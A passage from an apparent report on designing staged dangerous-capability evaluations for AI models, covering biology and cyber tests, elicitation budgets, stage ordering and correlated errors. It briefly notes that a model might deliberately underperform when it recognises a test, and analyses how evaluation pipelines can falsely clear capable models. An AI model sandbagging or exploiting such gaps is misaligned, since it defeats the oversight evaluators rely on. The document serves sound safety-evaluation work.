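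Some barriers make a harm less likely without making it impossible. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, but not an absolute one. A developer whose argument relies on such a barrier also has to estimate how many people could get past it.

An early clearance also depends on the performance level that evaluators set as the standard for a bottleneck, which is often expert performance. If novices with the model remain well below that level on the key tasks, the evaluators conclude that the bottleneck is still in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only when people approach expert level. If a mediocre technician could do enough damage, a model could be dangerous even when novices using it fall well short of the standard.

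Whether a person can supply the missing capability depends on what they already know and can do. The insiders in Gekker and colleagues' scenario can already program and know something about the target, so the team doesn't count general programming or researching the target from outside as critical capabilities. For a stranger, that research might be a bottleneck. The same low score could rule out an attack by a stranger but not one by an employee, so a criteria table may need separate rows for different attackers.

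A clearance based on a missing capability needs an expiry date, even if the developer never changes the model, because better tools or techniques may later let the same model pass the test. A model without internet access may fail a test that it would pass with access, and the Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may fail with today's tools and pass with tools released later. The Forum suggests leaving room for improvement in technique or treating results as valid for a limited time. The improvements can be large. Shah and colleagues cite work that used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise performance on one cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

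Other models can also supply the missing capability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but bad at working out the details, and another with the opposite strengths. Suppose Tern has A but lacks B, while a competitor's model, Plover, has B but lacks A. Each developer could test its own model perfectly and clear it, and an attacker could still complete the route by using both models.

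To deal with this, Tern's developer has to find out whether any model an attacker could obtain has the capability that Tern lacks. It doesn't have to test Tern with every other model. If an obtainable model has the capability, B is no longer a bottleneck, and the developer needs to test A. A competitor's release can therefore suddenly invalidate Tern's clearance.

An evaluator can rarely prove all of this, but can rely less on any one assumption. If a model appears to lack two capabilities that a route needs, the clearance still holds even if the evaluator is wrong about one of them. Evaluators can also test the same capability in several ways. Gekker and colleagues recommend this because each task contains hidden assumptions about how a model will approach it, so a capable model may fail for an incidental reason.

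Even a full simulation of the attack, which doesn't rely on a bottleneck, depends on the choice of scenario. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that does badly in one simulation might still pose a risk in a slightly different one. Simulating one route of attack wouldn't test skills that only another route requires.

### Biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons

The OpenAI framework puts biological and chemical weapons in one category and uses biological evaluations as indicators for both, so this is a real example of two routes with tests aimed mainly at one of them.

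This works well for escalation. Help with either biological or chemical weapons is enough for the High threshold, so a model that does well enough on the biological evaluations reaches it regardless of its chemistry capabilities. OpenAI has also committed to building safeguards against both kinds of threat, so it can decide to apply them without a chemical test.

Biology tests are weaker evidence for clearing a model, because a low score rules out only the biological route. A low score would also rule out the chemical route if the tests isolated an ability that both routes need, such as talking a novice through an unfamiliar laboratory procedure. But biology tests usually combine that ability with knowledge of biology. A model that fails to explain why a cell culture died may just know little about cells, and could still be good at explaining laboratory work in general. To rule out the chemical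 route as well, the evaluators would have to show that the model failed because it lacked the shared ability.

The wording of the Critical threshold makes the gap smaller. The condition about carrying out the whole process unaided mentions only biological threats, so biological tests can cover all of it. For the condition about helping an expert develop a new threat, OpenAI gives a biological example but doesn't exclude chemical threats, so biological tests could leave those untested.

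According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI was still using the combined biological and chemical category in September 2026, when it rated its Astra model High. Once a model has that rating, evaluators don't need to test separately for the chemical half of the High threshold, because the safeguards already apply. The lack of a separate chemical result matters for models with low biology scores, and for determining whether a model already rated High has reached Critical through chemistry.

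### Steps that a stalled model never tries

A coverage gap can also appear inside a single test. Cyber evaluators increasingly use ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack step by step. A model that gets stuck halfway never attempts the remaining steps, so a low score can reflect both steps it failed and steps it never reached.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

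If a model has to take the steps in order, a run that ends after step 16 has stalled on step 17 and provides no evidence about the last 15. Averaging across runs makes this harder to see. Ten runs that all end after step 16 leave those 15 steps untried. If five runs end after step 4 and five after step 28, the average is still 16, but only the last three steps are untried. An evaluator needs the results for each step to know what the model can do in the second half of the attack.

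AISI built its other range, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary office computing, so the steps it left untried were the main subject of the test. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure doesn't necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking operational technology. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from AISI, later reported that a newer version of the same model had finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. This doesn't show what the earlier version could have done, but a developer who had treated the first result as a weakness in operational technology would have had no basis for clearing the newer version.

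Whether untried steps are a coverage gap depends on the criterion. If the criterion is that the model can carry out the whole attack alone, failing a step that has no way around it shows that the model doesn't meet it, and the later steps don't need testing. They are a gap if the criterion is that the model can help a human attacker, who may not need help with the failed step. For example, an employee who already has access to the office computers might need help only with the equipment beyond those computers.

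How to test the later steps also depends on why the model stalled. AISI gave the models up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. A run that used up its tokens may only need a larger budget, which would measure the same ability more accurately. But a model that is stuck may never reach the later steps on any budget, so the evaluator has to test those steps some other way.

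Scoring intermediate milestones is the simplest improvement. Gekker and colleagues point out that without it, a model that gets 90% of a process right and fails at the end can score zero. The idea is well established; Shah and colleagues credit an example to 2024 work by Phuong and others. AISI's chart for "The Last Ones" has nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Milestones show where the untried steps begin but provide no evidence about those steps.

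To get that evidence, the evaluator can supply the step the model missed. For example, if the model can't find a password, the evaluator provides it and lets the model continue. This is a good imitation of a human attacker who can do that step alone. The evaluator has to record the help and shouldn't count the run as an unaided success. The help also has to be narrow, because a hint that explains how the network is arranged could make several later steps easier.

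Evaluators can also start the model from a later point in the attack, with the earlier steps already complete. Starting several runs at different points keeps one difficult step from leaving all the later ones untested. Gekker and colleagues describe a related method from 2024, in which evaluators divide each hacking task into sub-tasks and average the results. They consider this average more suitable for assessing how much a model could help human attackers, and a single score for the complete task more suitable for assessing what a model could do alone.

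A later start leaves the earlier steps untested. AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained initial access, so even a perfect score isn't evidence that a model can break into the network. The ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so starting later or supplying a password wouldn't test whether the model can avoid detection.

Testing every step separately doesn't replace a full run either. In a long attack, a model has to keep track of what it has found and recover from its own mistakes, whereas each separate test starts it in a tidy situation. Small failure rates also add up. A model that completes each of 32 steps 95% of the time, with no retries and independent failures, would finish the whole chain in only about 19% of runs. An evaluator who ran only the separate tests would overestimate this model as an independent attacker, while one who ran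 only the full chain might not notice that it could help a human with any step. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, from a company that tests models' hacking abilities, recommends using long scenarios alongside harder tests of single tasks.

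## How well cheap early tests predict costly later ones

A developer who clears a model because it is generally weak assumes that its dangerous capabilities don't far exceed its general ability. Microsoft relies heavily on this assumption because its first stage has no questions about weapons. Researchers can test it by giving many models both general and hazard-related benchmarks and checking whether the models rank similarly on both. The rankings are close for written knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking, but there is much less evidence about what happens in a laboratory.

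### General ability and hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on twelve general benchmarks into one capabilities score, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates the models. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' order on that score with their order on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The result was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (Ren and colleagues give these as negative numbers, because they score WMDP so that less hazardous knowledge counts as safer.)

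For comparison, the team's general benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. On these figures, WMDP is close to being another test of general ability. The computing power used in training, which a developer knows before running any tests, predicted biology scores even better, at 0.911 among the models with available compute estimates.

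Two papers from 2026 also find that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' scores on general benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that this factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* puts the share at 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark correlations* that the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, and 0.68 when they cover different subjects.

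These three analyses don't separate hazard tests from other tests, so the 2024 figures are more direct evidence. SecureBio, which builds biosecurity tests, now publishes a biology index calculated with Epoch's method. Comparing it with Epoch's general index, model by model, would update the evidence.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, also fit the assumption. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss and OpenAI's o4-mini scored similarly on general and biology benchmarks, although gpt-oss had half as much biology in its initial training data. Either the smaller amount of biology data was enough, or general ability made up the difference.

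### What a high correlation leaves open

Even when general-ability and hazard scores have a correlation of 0.875, a developer can misjudge a single model. Suppose both scores follow a bell curve, and the developer clears a model whose general ability is one standard deviation below average. Its expected hazard score is 0.875 standard deviations below average, but actual scores vary around that with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.875²), or about 0.48. About one in 28 such models would have more hazardous knowledge than average. With a correlation of 0.73, about one in seven would.

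The correlation also depends on how different the models are. Epoch AI warns that models released many years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which pushes correlations up. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to one hundreds of times larger. A developer usually has to judge models that are much closer together. If the spread in general ability shrinks to a fraction k of what it was, and the underlying relation stays the same, a correlation r becomes:

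r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Halving the spread lowers the correlation from 0.875 to 0.67. Cutting it to a quarter lowers the correlation to 0.41, barely above the level that Ren and colleagues treat as low.

Correlations measured on only a few models can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether the behaviour of AI agents is risky. One of the benchmark's measures correlated at 0.85 with MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across twenty. The benchmark doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but a developer who compares a hazard test with a general one on nine models could similarly overestimate how closely the two are related.

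Some skills can also be nearly unrelated even when there is a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, much weaker dimension that distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. A screening stage with many maths problems could underrate such a model, even though its agentic skills may matter more to a hacker. The second dimension is only borderline significant, so it supports including agentic tests in the first stage but doesn't prove that general screening is flawed.

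A screening test of general ability can't show whether a model meets a criterion about what it tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models choose to use harmful tools, and found that this was largely unrelated to their general ability.

Refusal rates also cannot replace a capability test. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared how often 32 models refused biological requests and how often their output was functionally hazardous. GPT-5.2 refused 42% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet both produced hazardous output about 24% of the time. Models that refused more than 90% of requests produced very little hazardous output, but that is evidence about their safeguards rather than their abilities.

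### Models with narrow training

The most obvious exceptions are models built for one subject. METR's template policy allows its light set of tests only if a model scores below the general thresholds, scores below the thresholds on cheap hazard benchmarks, and has no special training on chemical or biological data such as DNA sequences. METR adds that biological design tools may need evaluations beyond those in the template.

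The third condition is necessary because the other two could clear a sequence model for irrelevant reasons. A model trained on proteins may be unable to answer questions in English, so it would fail every general benchmark and written biology test, however good it was at designing proteins. Epoch AI similarly notes that highly specialized models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their field.

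Specialized models need a different first stage from language models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer checks models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules against emerging research to see how well they predict complex biological interactions. Language models get written benchmarks such as LAB-Bench and WMDP.

But a model can solve some sequence tests with simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its chemical letters, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Two models may therefore both score high even if only one has biological skill.

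An evaluator could test a language model and a biological sequence model separately but never together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists the combination of language models with biological tools among the important capabilities its evaluation left out.

Tests of a model before fine-tuning can understate what an attacker could get from it. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as good as possible at biology. The model's scores improved substantially on many biology benchmarks, but it still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the benchmarks, where it led by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so the improvement was not large enough to change the decision.

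A general-purpose model can also be unusually strong in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. AISI found that both models also substantially exceeded its earlier trends for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape*, however, describes frontier capabilities overall as still on trend.

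General screening would have flagged both models, because they were among the best available at almost everything. Models somewhat behind the frontier are harder to judge. If hacking ability can jump seven months ahead of its trend, a developer shouldn't assume that a model six months behind in general ability is also six months behind in hacking. The improvement was uneven even within cybersecurity. Epoch found a clear leap in Mythos Preview's ability to write code that exploits a known flaw, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

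### Biology on paper and at the bench

Most of these correlations are between written tests, so they don't show whether written tests predict what people can do with a model's help. The best evidence on that comes from biology.

Results on written tests were alarming by early 2025. On the Virology Capabilities Test, expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts. Models also appeared to help beginners with written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an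 expert baseline.

Hong and colleagues then tested the same kind of help in a laboratory. The 77 novices in the group with language models could use o3 and other leading mid-2025 models, which the team chose partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

| Comparison | With language models | Without |
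|---|---|---|
| Written virology questions | 43.8% (o3 alone) | 22.1% (experts) |
| Novices' accuracy on written biology problems | 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Baseline |
| Novices who completed the core laboratory sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Novices' success on a typical laboratory task, estimated | 1.42 times as high (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) | Baseline |

The team estimated the figure of 1.42 with a statistical model that pools all five tasks, and it built that model after seeing how few people had finished. The interval runs from a moderately lower success rate to more than double the rate. Its top is just below the bottom of the interval for written problems, but the two studies measured different things, and their best estimates are far apart.

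Language models helped with some of the work. Of the people who had them, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmarks and the trial. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The second is that the participants may have used the models badly. For example, 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues' results support the second explanation, since models working alone often did better than novices using them. But participants who used the models more in the laboratory were no more successful at growing cells, so practice alone may not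 be enough.

The trial is more realistic than a quiz but much less precise. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as proof that the models don't help would be making the same mistake as one who stops testing after ten failed attempts.

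One of the trial's authors writes in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that the trial could underestimate the risk, because people may learn to use models better than the participants did and other companies may build tools on top of those models. The trial also covered only novices doing established laboratory work.

A test with experts gave a very different impression. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 improved a cloning method's efficiency 79-fold over several rounds of experiments. By contrast, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial often misled novices about molecular cloning. The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI was reporting on its own model and improving a method is a different task from following one. But an uplift trial with novices can't show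 whether a model meets a criterion about experts.

Cybersecurity tests show the same pattern of an early warning followed by a weaker later result. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model showed more theoretical knowledge of security than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but that its results in practical hacking challenges indicated no greater risk.

Early and late tests can also agree. In its developers' tests, the model Beam scored 62.4% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 78.2% for the best model in their comparison. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), agentic tests and evidence from human users likewise suggested that Beam added little to what people could already do with models they can download. This compares Beam only with those models, so it doesn't show that Beam is harmless.

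### High scores and low scores support different conclusions

When a written test indicates more danger than laboratory tests confirm, a staged pipeline mostly wastes money by sending a harmless model to an expensive later stage. It falsely clears a dangerous model only when the written test understates the danger.

Developers long relied on low scores in early tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, since a model that can't pass a biology quiz seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported that Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, thought AI companies were implicitly using low benchmark scores to justify their releases.

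That reasoning is plausible, but Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't test it. They chose models with high scores and found that a high score doesn't guarantee a large benefit to novices. Testing whether a low score guarantees a small benefit would require giving novices a model that had scored badly. Beam is the nearest example, and it is only one model.

The argument is also no longer much use for the strongest models, because they now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that language models let amateurs develop biological weapons. It attributes this mostly to how little the tests can show, and considers Anthropic's decision to adopt stronger precautions largely justified.

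### When the setup lowers the score

Poor elicitation can lead more directly to a false clearance. The later stage may find a capability that the first stage missed but could have found with a larger budget or better tools.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token budget affects performance. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models could complete 80% of the time. For the most advanced models, the estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. No model AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

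A token budget that was adequate last year may be too small now. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, reports that older models gained less from extra tokens, while models from November 2025 onwards could use 10 to 50 times the usual amount. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the developer's cut-off were 10%, testing with the smaller budget would wrongly clear the model.

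A single run with the larger budget of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, but running many tasks several times each would cost far more. Extra computing doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, for example, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

The scaffold around a model can also affect the score. In the project with Irregular, AISI used a tool that let models keep track of more history, and AISI couldn't say precisely how much of the models' performance came from the scaffold. Suppose a model scores 60% on a screening test with a basic scaffold and 95% with one that handles long tasks better. If the cut-off were 80%, the model would go on to further testing only with the better scaffold.

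Testing the wrong version can have the same effect. According to Epoch, some evaluators compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and found the two about equal at hacking. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which made the difference harder to see.

A model might also underperform deliberately if it recognises that it is being tested. Giving it more tokens wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it could waste those too.

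Shah and colleagues consider it an open question how much elicitation is enough, because testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance.

### Documented false clearances

None of these studies documents a case in which a developer cleared a model on early tests and a later test showed that the same model had been above the threshold, though none was designed to look for one. AISI's experiments show that tests run on a small budget can miss a capability, but they don't show that any developer has cleared a model as a result.

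OpenAI placed o3 below the High threshold, even though the model outscored most virologists on a written test in their own field. Hong and colleagues later included o3 among the models in their trial and found no significant benefit to novices overall. This result is consistent with OpenAI's decision, but the trial was too small to confirm it, and participants could switch between o3 and several other models.

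Nobody has much reason to find out whether early tests predict later ones. A developer skips the later stages because the early result seems clear, and if that result is wrong, the mistake stays hidden unless someone checks. Models also change faster than the slow tests can follow. METR points out that four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

Without follow-up tests on cleared models, the lack of known false clearances puts no upper limit on how often they happen. If someone had run every later stage on 30 cleared models and found no false clearances, the true rate would probably be below 10%.

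## Choosing the order of the stages

Putting the cheapest stage first usually saves money. The order also determines which tests most models never take. It has little effect on how many dangerous models the pipeline detects, which depends much more on whether one low result is enough to clear a model.

### The cheapest order

If any stage can end testing with a clearance, and the stages' results are statistically independent, running the stages in increasing order of cost divided by the chance of stopping gives the lowest average cost. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits this rule to Mitten, Boothroyd and Kadane, who found it independently in the 1960s.

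For example, suppose the benchmarks in Tern's pipeline cost 1 unit, red-teaming costs 20 and the uplift trial costs 200. The benchmarks clear 60% of the models that take them, and each of the other stages clears half. The ratios are about 1.7, 40 and 400, so the stages should run in that order. Every model takes the benchmarks, 40% go on to red-teaming, and 20% reach the trial. The expected cost is:

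1 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 200) = 49

Running everything on every model would cost 221.

The rule follows from comparing two neighbouring stages, i and j, with costs cᵢ and cⱼ and stopping chances qᵢ and qⱼ. Running i first costs cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)cⱼ on average, and running j first costs cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)cᵢ. The first sum is smaller when cᵢ/qᵢ is less than cⱼ/qⱼ. Swapping the two doesn't affect the other stages, because a model has the same chance of getting past both in either order. A developer can therefore lower the average cost by swapping out-of-order neighbours until the ratios run from lowest to highest.

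The test with the lowest ratio of cost to the fraction of models it stops goes first, even if another test is cheaper. A test that costs 10 and stops 10% of models has a ratio of 100, so it belongs after one that costs 20 and stops 50%, which has a ratio of 40.

The rule also assumes that a low result at any one stage can clear the model. If the threshold joins its conditions with "or", only a success can end testing early. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the mathematics, gives the rule for that case, which divides each stage's cost by its chance of success instead.

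Many harms require some abilities and allow a choice among others. An ability that every route needs is a good one to test first. The burglar from earlier had to get into the building, then either crack the safe or persuade an employee to open it. If the three tests are equally expensive and he has an even chance of passing each, an examiner who first tests whether he can get in needs 1.75 tests on average. One who starts with safe-cracking needs 2.25, because a burglar who fails that test might still persuade the employee.

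### Fewer false alarms, more false clearances

Suppose the three stages flag a capable model with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, and their errors are independent. If a low result at any stage clears the model, the pipeline catches it only when every stage flags it:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

About 23 in every 100 capable models get a false clearance, although no single stage misses more than ten. If all three stages run and any flag counts, the pipeline misses only the models that get past all of them:

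1 − (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.9995

Counting a flag from any stage catches 99.95% of dangerous models but causes more false alarms. If each stage wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, this rule wrongly flags 27% of them, compared with 0.1% if every stage must flag a model. A developer has to weigh unnecessary safeguards on many harmless models against releasing some dangerous ones without safeguards.

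If a flag from any stage counts, the evaluators can stop at the first one, so the cost can be lower than the full 221. With the costs and stopping chances in Tern's pipeline, the average cost is 73 if each stage flags every model it doesn't clear.

Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022), in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, studied the same choice for COVID-19 testing. They simulated 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, with a rapid test that catches 70% of infections and a laboratory test that catches 90%. Retesting only the rapid-test positives in the laboratory needed 16,400 laboratory tests. It found 12,600 infections, missed 7,400 and produced 48 false positives. A developer who clears models on a low benchmark score is following this plan. Retesting only the negatives needed 83,600 laboratory tests and found 19,400 infections, but produced 3,952 false positives.

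Adding a stage to such a pipeline can't raise the share of capable models it catches, because the new stage is one more chance to clear them. If three independent stages are to catch 95% together, each has to catch about 98.3%. Designers of face-detection software handle this by making each stage lenient. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) gives an example with 15 stages, each of which must keep 99.5% of faces but may let through half of the other image regions. Together, the stages keep about 93% of faces and only about 3 in 100,000 of the other regions.

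An AI evaluator can make an early stage lenient by making it easy. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* for tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of their three examples, points the model to the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only weak evidence of danger. If the first result is worrying, the evaluator can then run the more realistic BountyBench and the larger, more expensive CyberGym.

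Stopping after HonestCyberEval mostly reduces precision, since all three evaluations test the same basic skill. But BountyBench also includes a wider range of tasks from the attack process, and an early stop could leave some of those untested. All three leave out some kinds of attack, such as codebreaking, and reordering them wouldn't change that.

### When stages make the same mistakes

Errors at different stages are rarely independent. A model can score too low at several stages because its token budget is too small or because it deliberately underperforms. The table compares independent errors with errors that overlap as much as possible, meaning that the other stages also miss every model the best stage misses.

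| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models caught if every stage must flag | 77% | 90% |
| Capable models caught if any flag counts | 99.95% | 95% |
| Harmless models flagged if every stage must flag | 0.1% | 10% |
| Harmless models flagged if any flag counts | 27% | 10% |

The more the stages' errors fall on the same models, the less it matters whether the rule requires a flag from every stage or from only one. Errors can also fall on different models, for instance if quizzes underrate good hackers and hacking tasks underrate good biologists. If no two stages missed the same capable model, requiring a flag from every stage would catch only 75% of capable models, while requiring only one would catch them all.

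For two stages that catch shares s₁ and s₂ of capable models, a covariance term measures the overlap. The formulas are standard in diagnostic testing and appear, for example, in a study of a sheep disease, *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*:

P(both flag) = s₁s₂ + cov

P(at least one flags) = 1 − [(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + cov]

Two stages that each catch 90% of capable models would miss 1% of them if their errors were independent and a flag from either stage counted. A correlation of only 0.21 between their errors would raise that to 2.9%.

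Developers often use language models to grade answers, so two stages with entirely different questions can still share errors if the same model grades both. Choosing a second grader from another developer should help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer. It won't remove the problem, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was especially strong among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

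Correlated results can also change the cheapest order. A model that gets past the benchmarks will often do well in red-teaming too. Suppose red-teaming clears half of all models but only 2% of those that get past the benchmarks, while the uplift trial still clears half of the models that reach it. The ratio for red-teaming rises from 40 to 1,000, so the trial, with a ratio of 400, should now come before it. The new order has an expected cost of 85, compared with 87.4 for the original. Both are far above the 49 the developer would have budgeted by assuming independence.

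Finding the order that uses the fewest resources is a hard computing problem when there are many correlated stages, as Munagala, Babu and colleagues explain for database searches in *The pipelined set cover problem* (2005). Three stages have only six possible orders, so a developer can compare them all. Getting the probabilities needed for that comparison is harder, because a pipeline that stops early collects later results only for the models that got past the earlier stages. Accuracy estimates from such data are generally biased unless the analysis accounts for this selection, according to *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*.

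### Which tests most models never take

Pokharel and colleagues point out that two tests catch the same share of infections in either order. The same is true of three stages that must all flag a model, since 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 have the same product in any order. Correlated errors don't change this, provided each stage gives the same result wherever it comes in the sequence. But the order does affect how many models take each test. With the original costs and independent stopping chances, the results are:

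| Order | Expected cost | Take benchmarks | Take red-teaming | Take uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, red-teaming, trial | 49 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Red-teaming, benchmarks, trial | 60.5 | 50% | 100% | 20% |
| Benchmarks, trial, red-teaming | 85 | 100% | 20% | 40% |
| Trial, red-teaming, benchmarks | 210.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% |

In the cheapest order, four in five models never reach the uplift trial. Each of those models has a coverage gap unless another result establishes how much the model helps novices. Red-teaming every model would cost only 11.5 units more on average than the cheapest order, and may be worthwhile if experts test something the benchmarks can't.

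The cost rule ignores what a developer could learn from a test that can't end the evaluation early. Suppose a short chemistry test is the pipeline's only evidence about chemical weapons, but a low score on it isn't enough to clear a model. The test then has no chance of stopping the evaluation, so the rule puts it last, where few models would reach it. If the test costs 2 units, giving it to every model at the start would raise the expected cost only from 49 to 51.

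There is a good case for moving the least redundant test forward like this. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues similarly that a safety technique whose failures don't coincide with those of other techniques can be more valuable than a more reliable one whose failures do. Likewise, a mediocre chemistry test may deserve an earlier place than another excellent virology test. But a worrying chemistry result must then be enough to keep testing going, even if a low biology score would otherwise clear the model.

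### All areas at once, or one at a time

A developer with several risk areas can give all of them a shallow test first or finish one before starting the next. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot that takes the first approach. Automated tests cover many areas within a few days. Concerning or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of tailored elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include uplift studies.

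The advantage of testing every area briefly first is clearest when time is short. Suppose a team has eight weeks to test four areas. If it starts with biology and needs every tier, it could spend seven weeks on biology and have one left for the other three areas. It could instead spend the first week on all four, then give the remaining seven to whichever looks most concerning.

The drawback is that the first results in every area then come from the least accurate tests. AISI has low confidence that its light tier brings out a model's full capabilities, and considers it an open question how far one tier's results can substitute for a higher tier's. It also found that performance varies greatly between kinds of cyber task, so even a shallow cybersecurity evaluation needs some tasks of each kind.

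If the areas have separate thresholds, finishing one before starting another doesn't reduce the expected cost, because a clearance for biology doesn't shorten the cyber tests. Within a single threshold, finishing one route to a harm before starting the next can reduce it, because half-testing two routes may settle neither. Ünlüyurt reports that this approach has the lowest expected cost if each route needs its own set of capabilities and the tests are independent and free of errors. For more complicated combinations of capabilities, it can be arbitrarily worse than the best order.

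A sensible compromise is to test every threshold shallowly first, then work through the areas that look worrying one route at a time. Any spare time can go to areas that look clear but may not be. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies this idea for individual prompts, ranking those that remain unresolved after a shallow test and running the highest-ranked ones many more times.

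### Too few tests at higher levels of danger

A pipeline may test moderate capabilities well and severe ones hardly at all. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a theoretical model of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all danger on one scale and order the tests by the severity they can detect. The detection rate, r(y), describes how well the tests work at level y. Evaluators estimate an AI system's danger as the highest level they detect. The model assumes no false positives, so a system always fails tests above its true level.

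If the threshold is at level y* and the system's true level is T, the chance of missing the crossing is:

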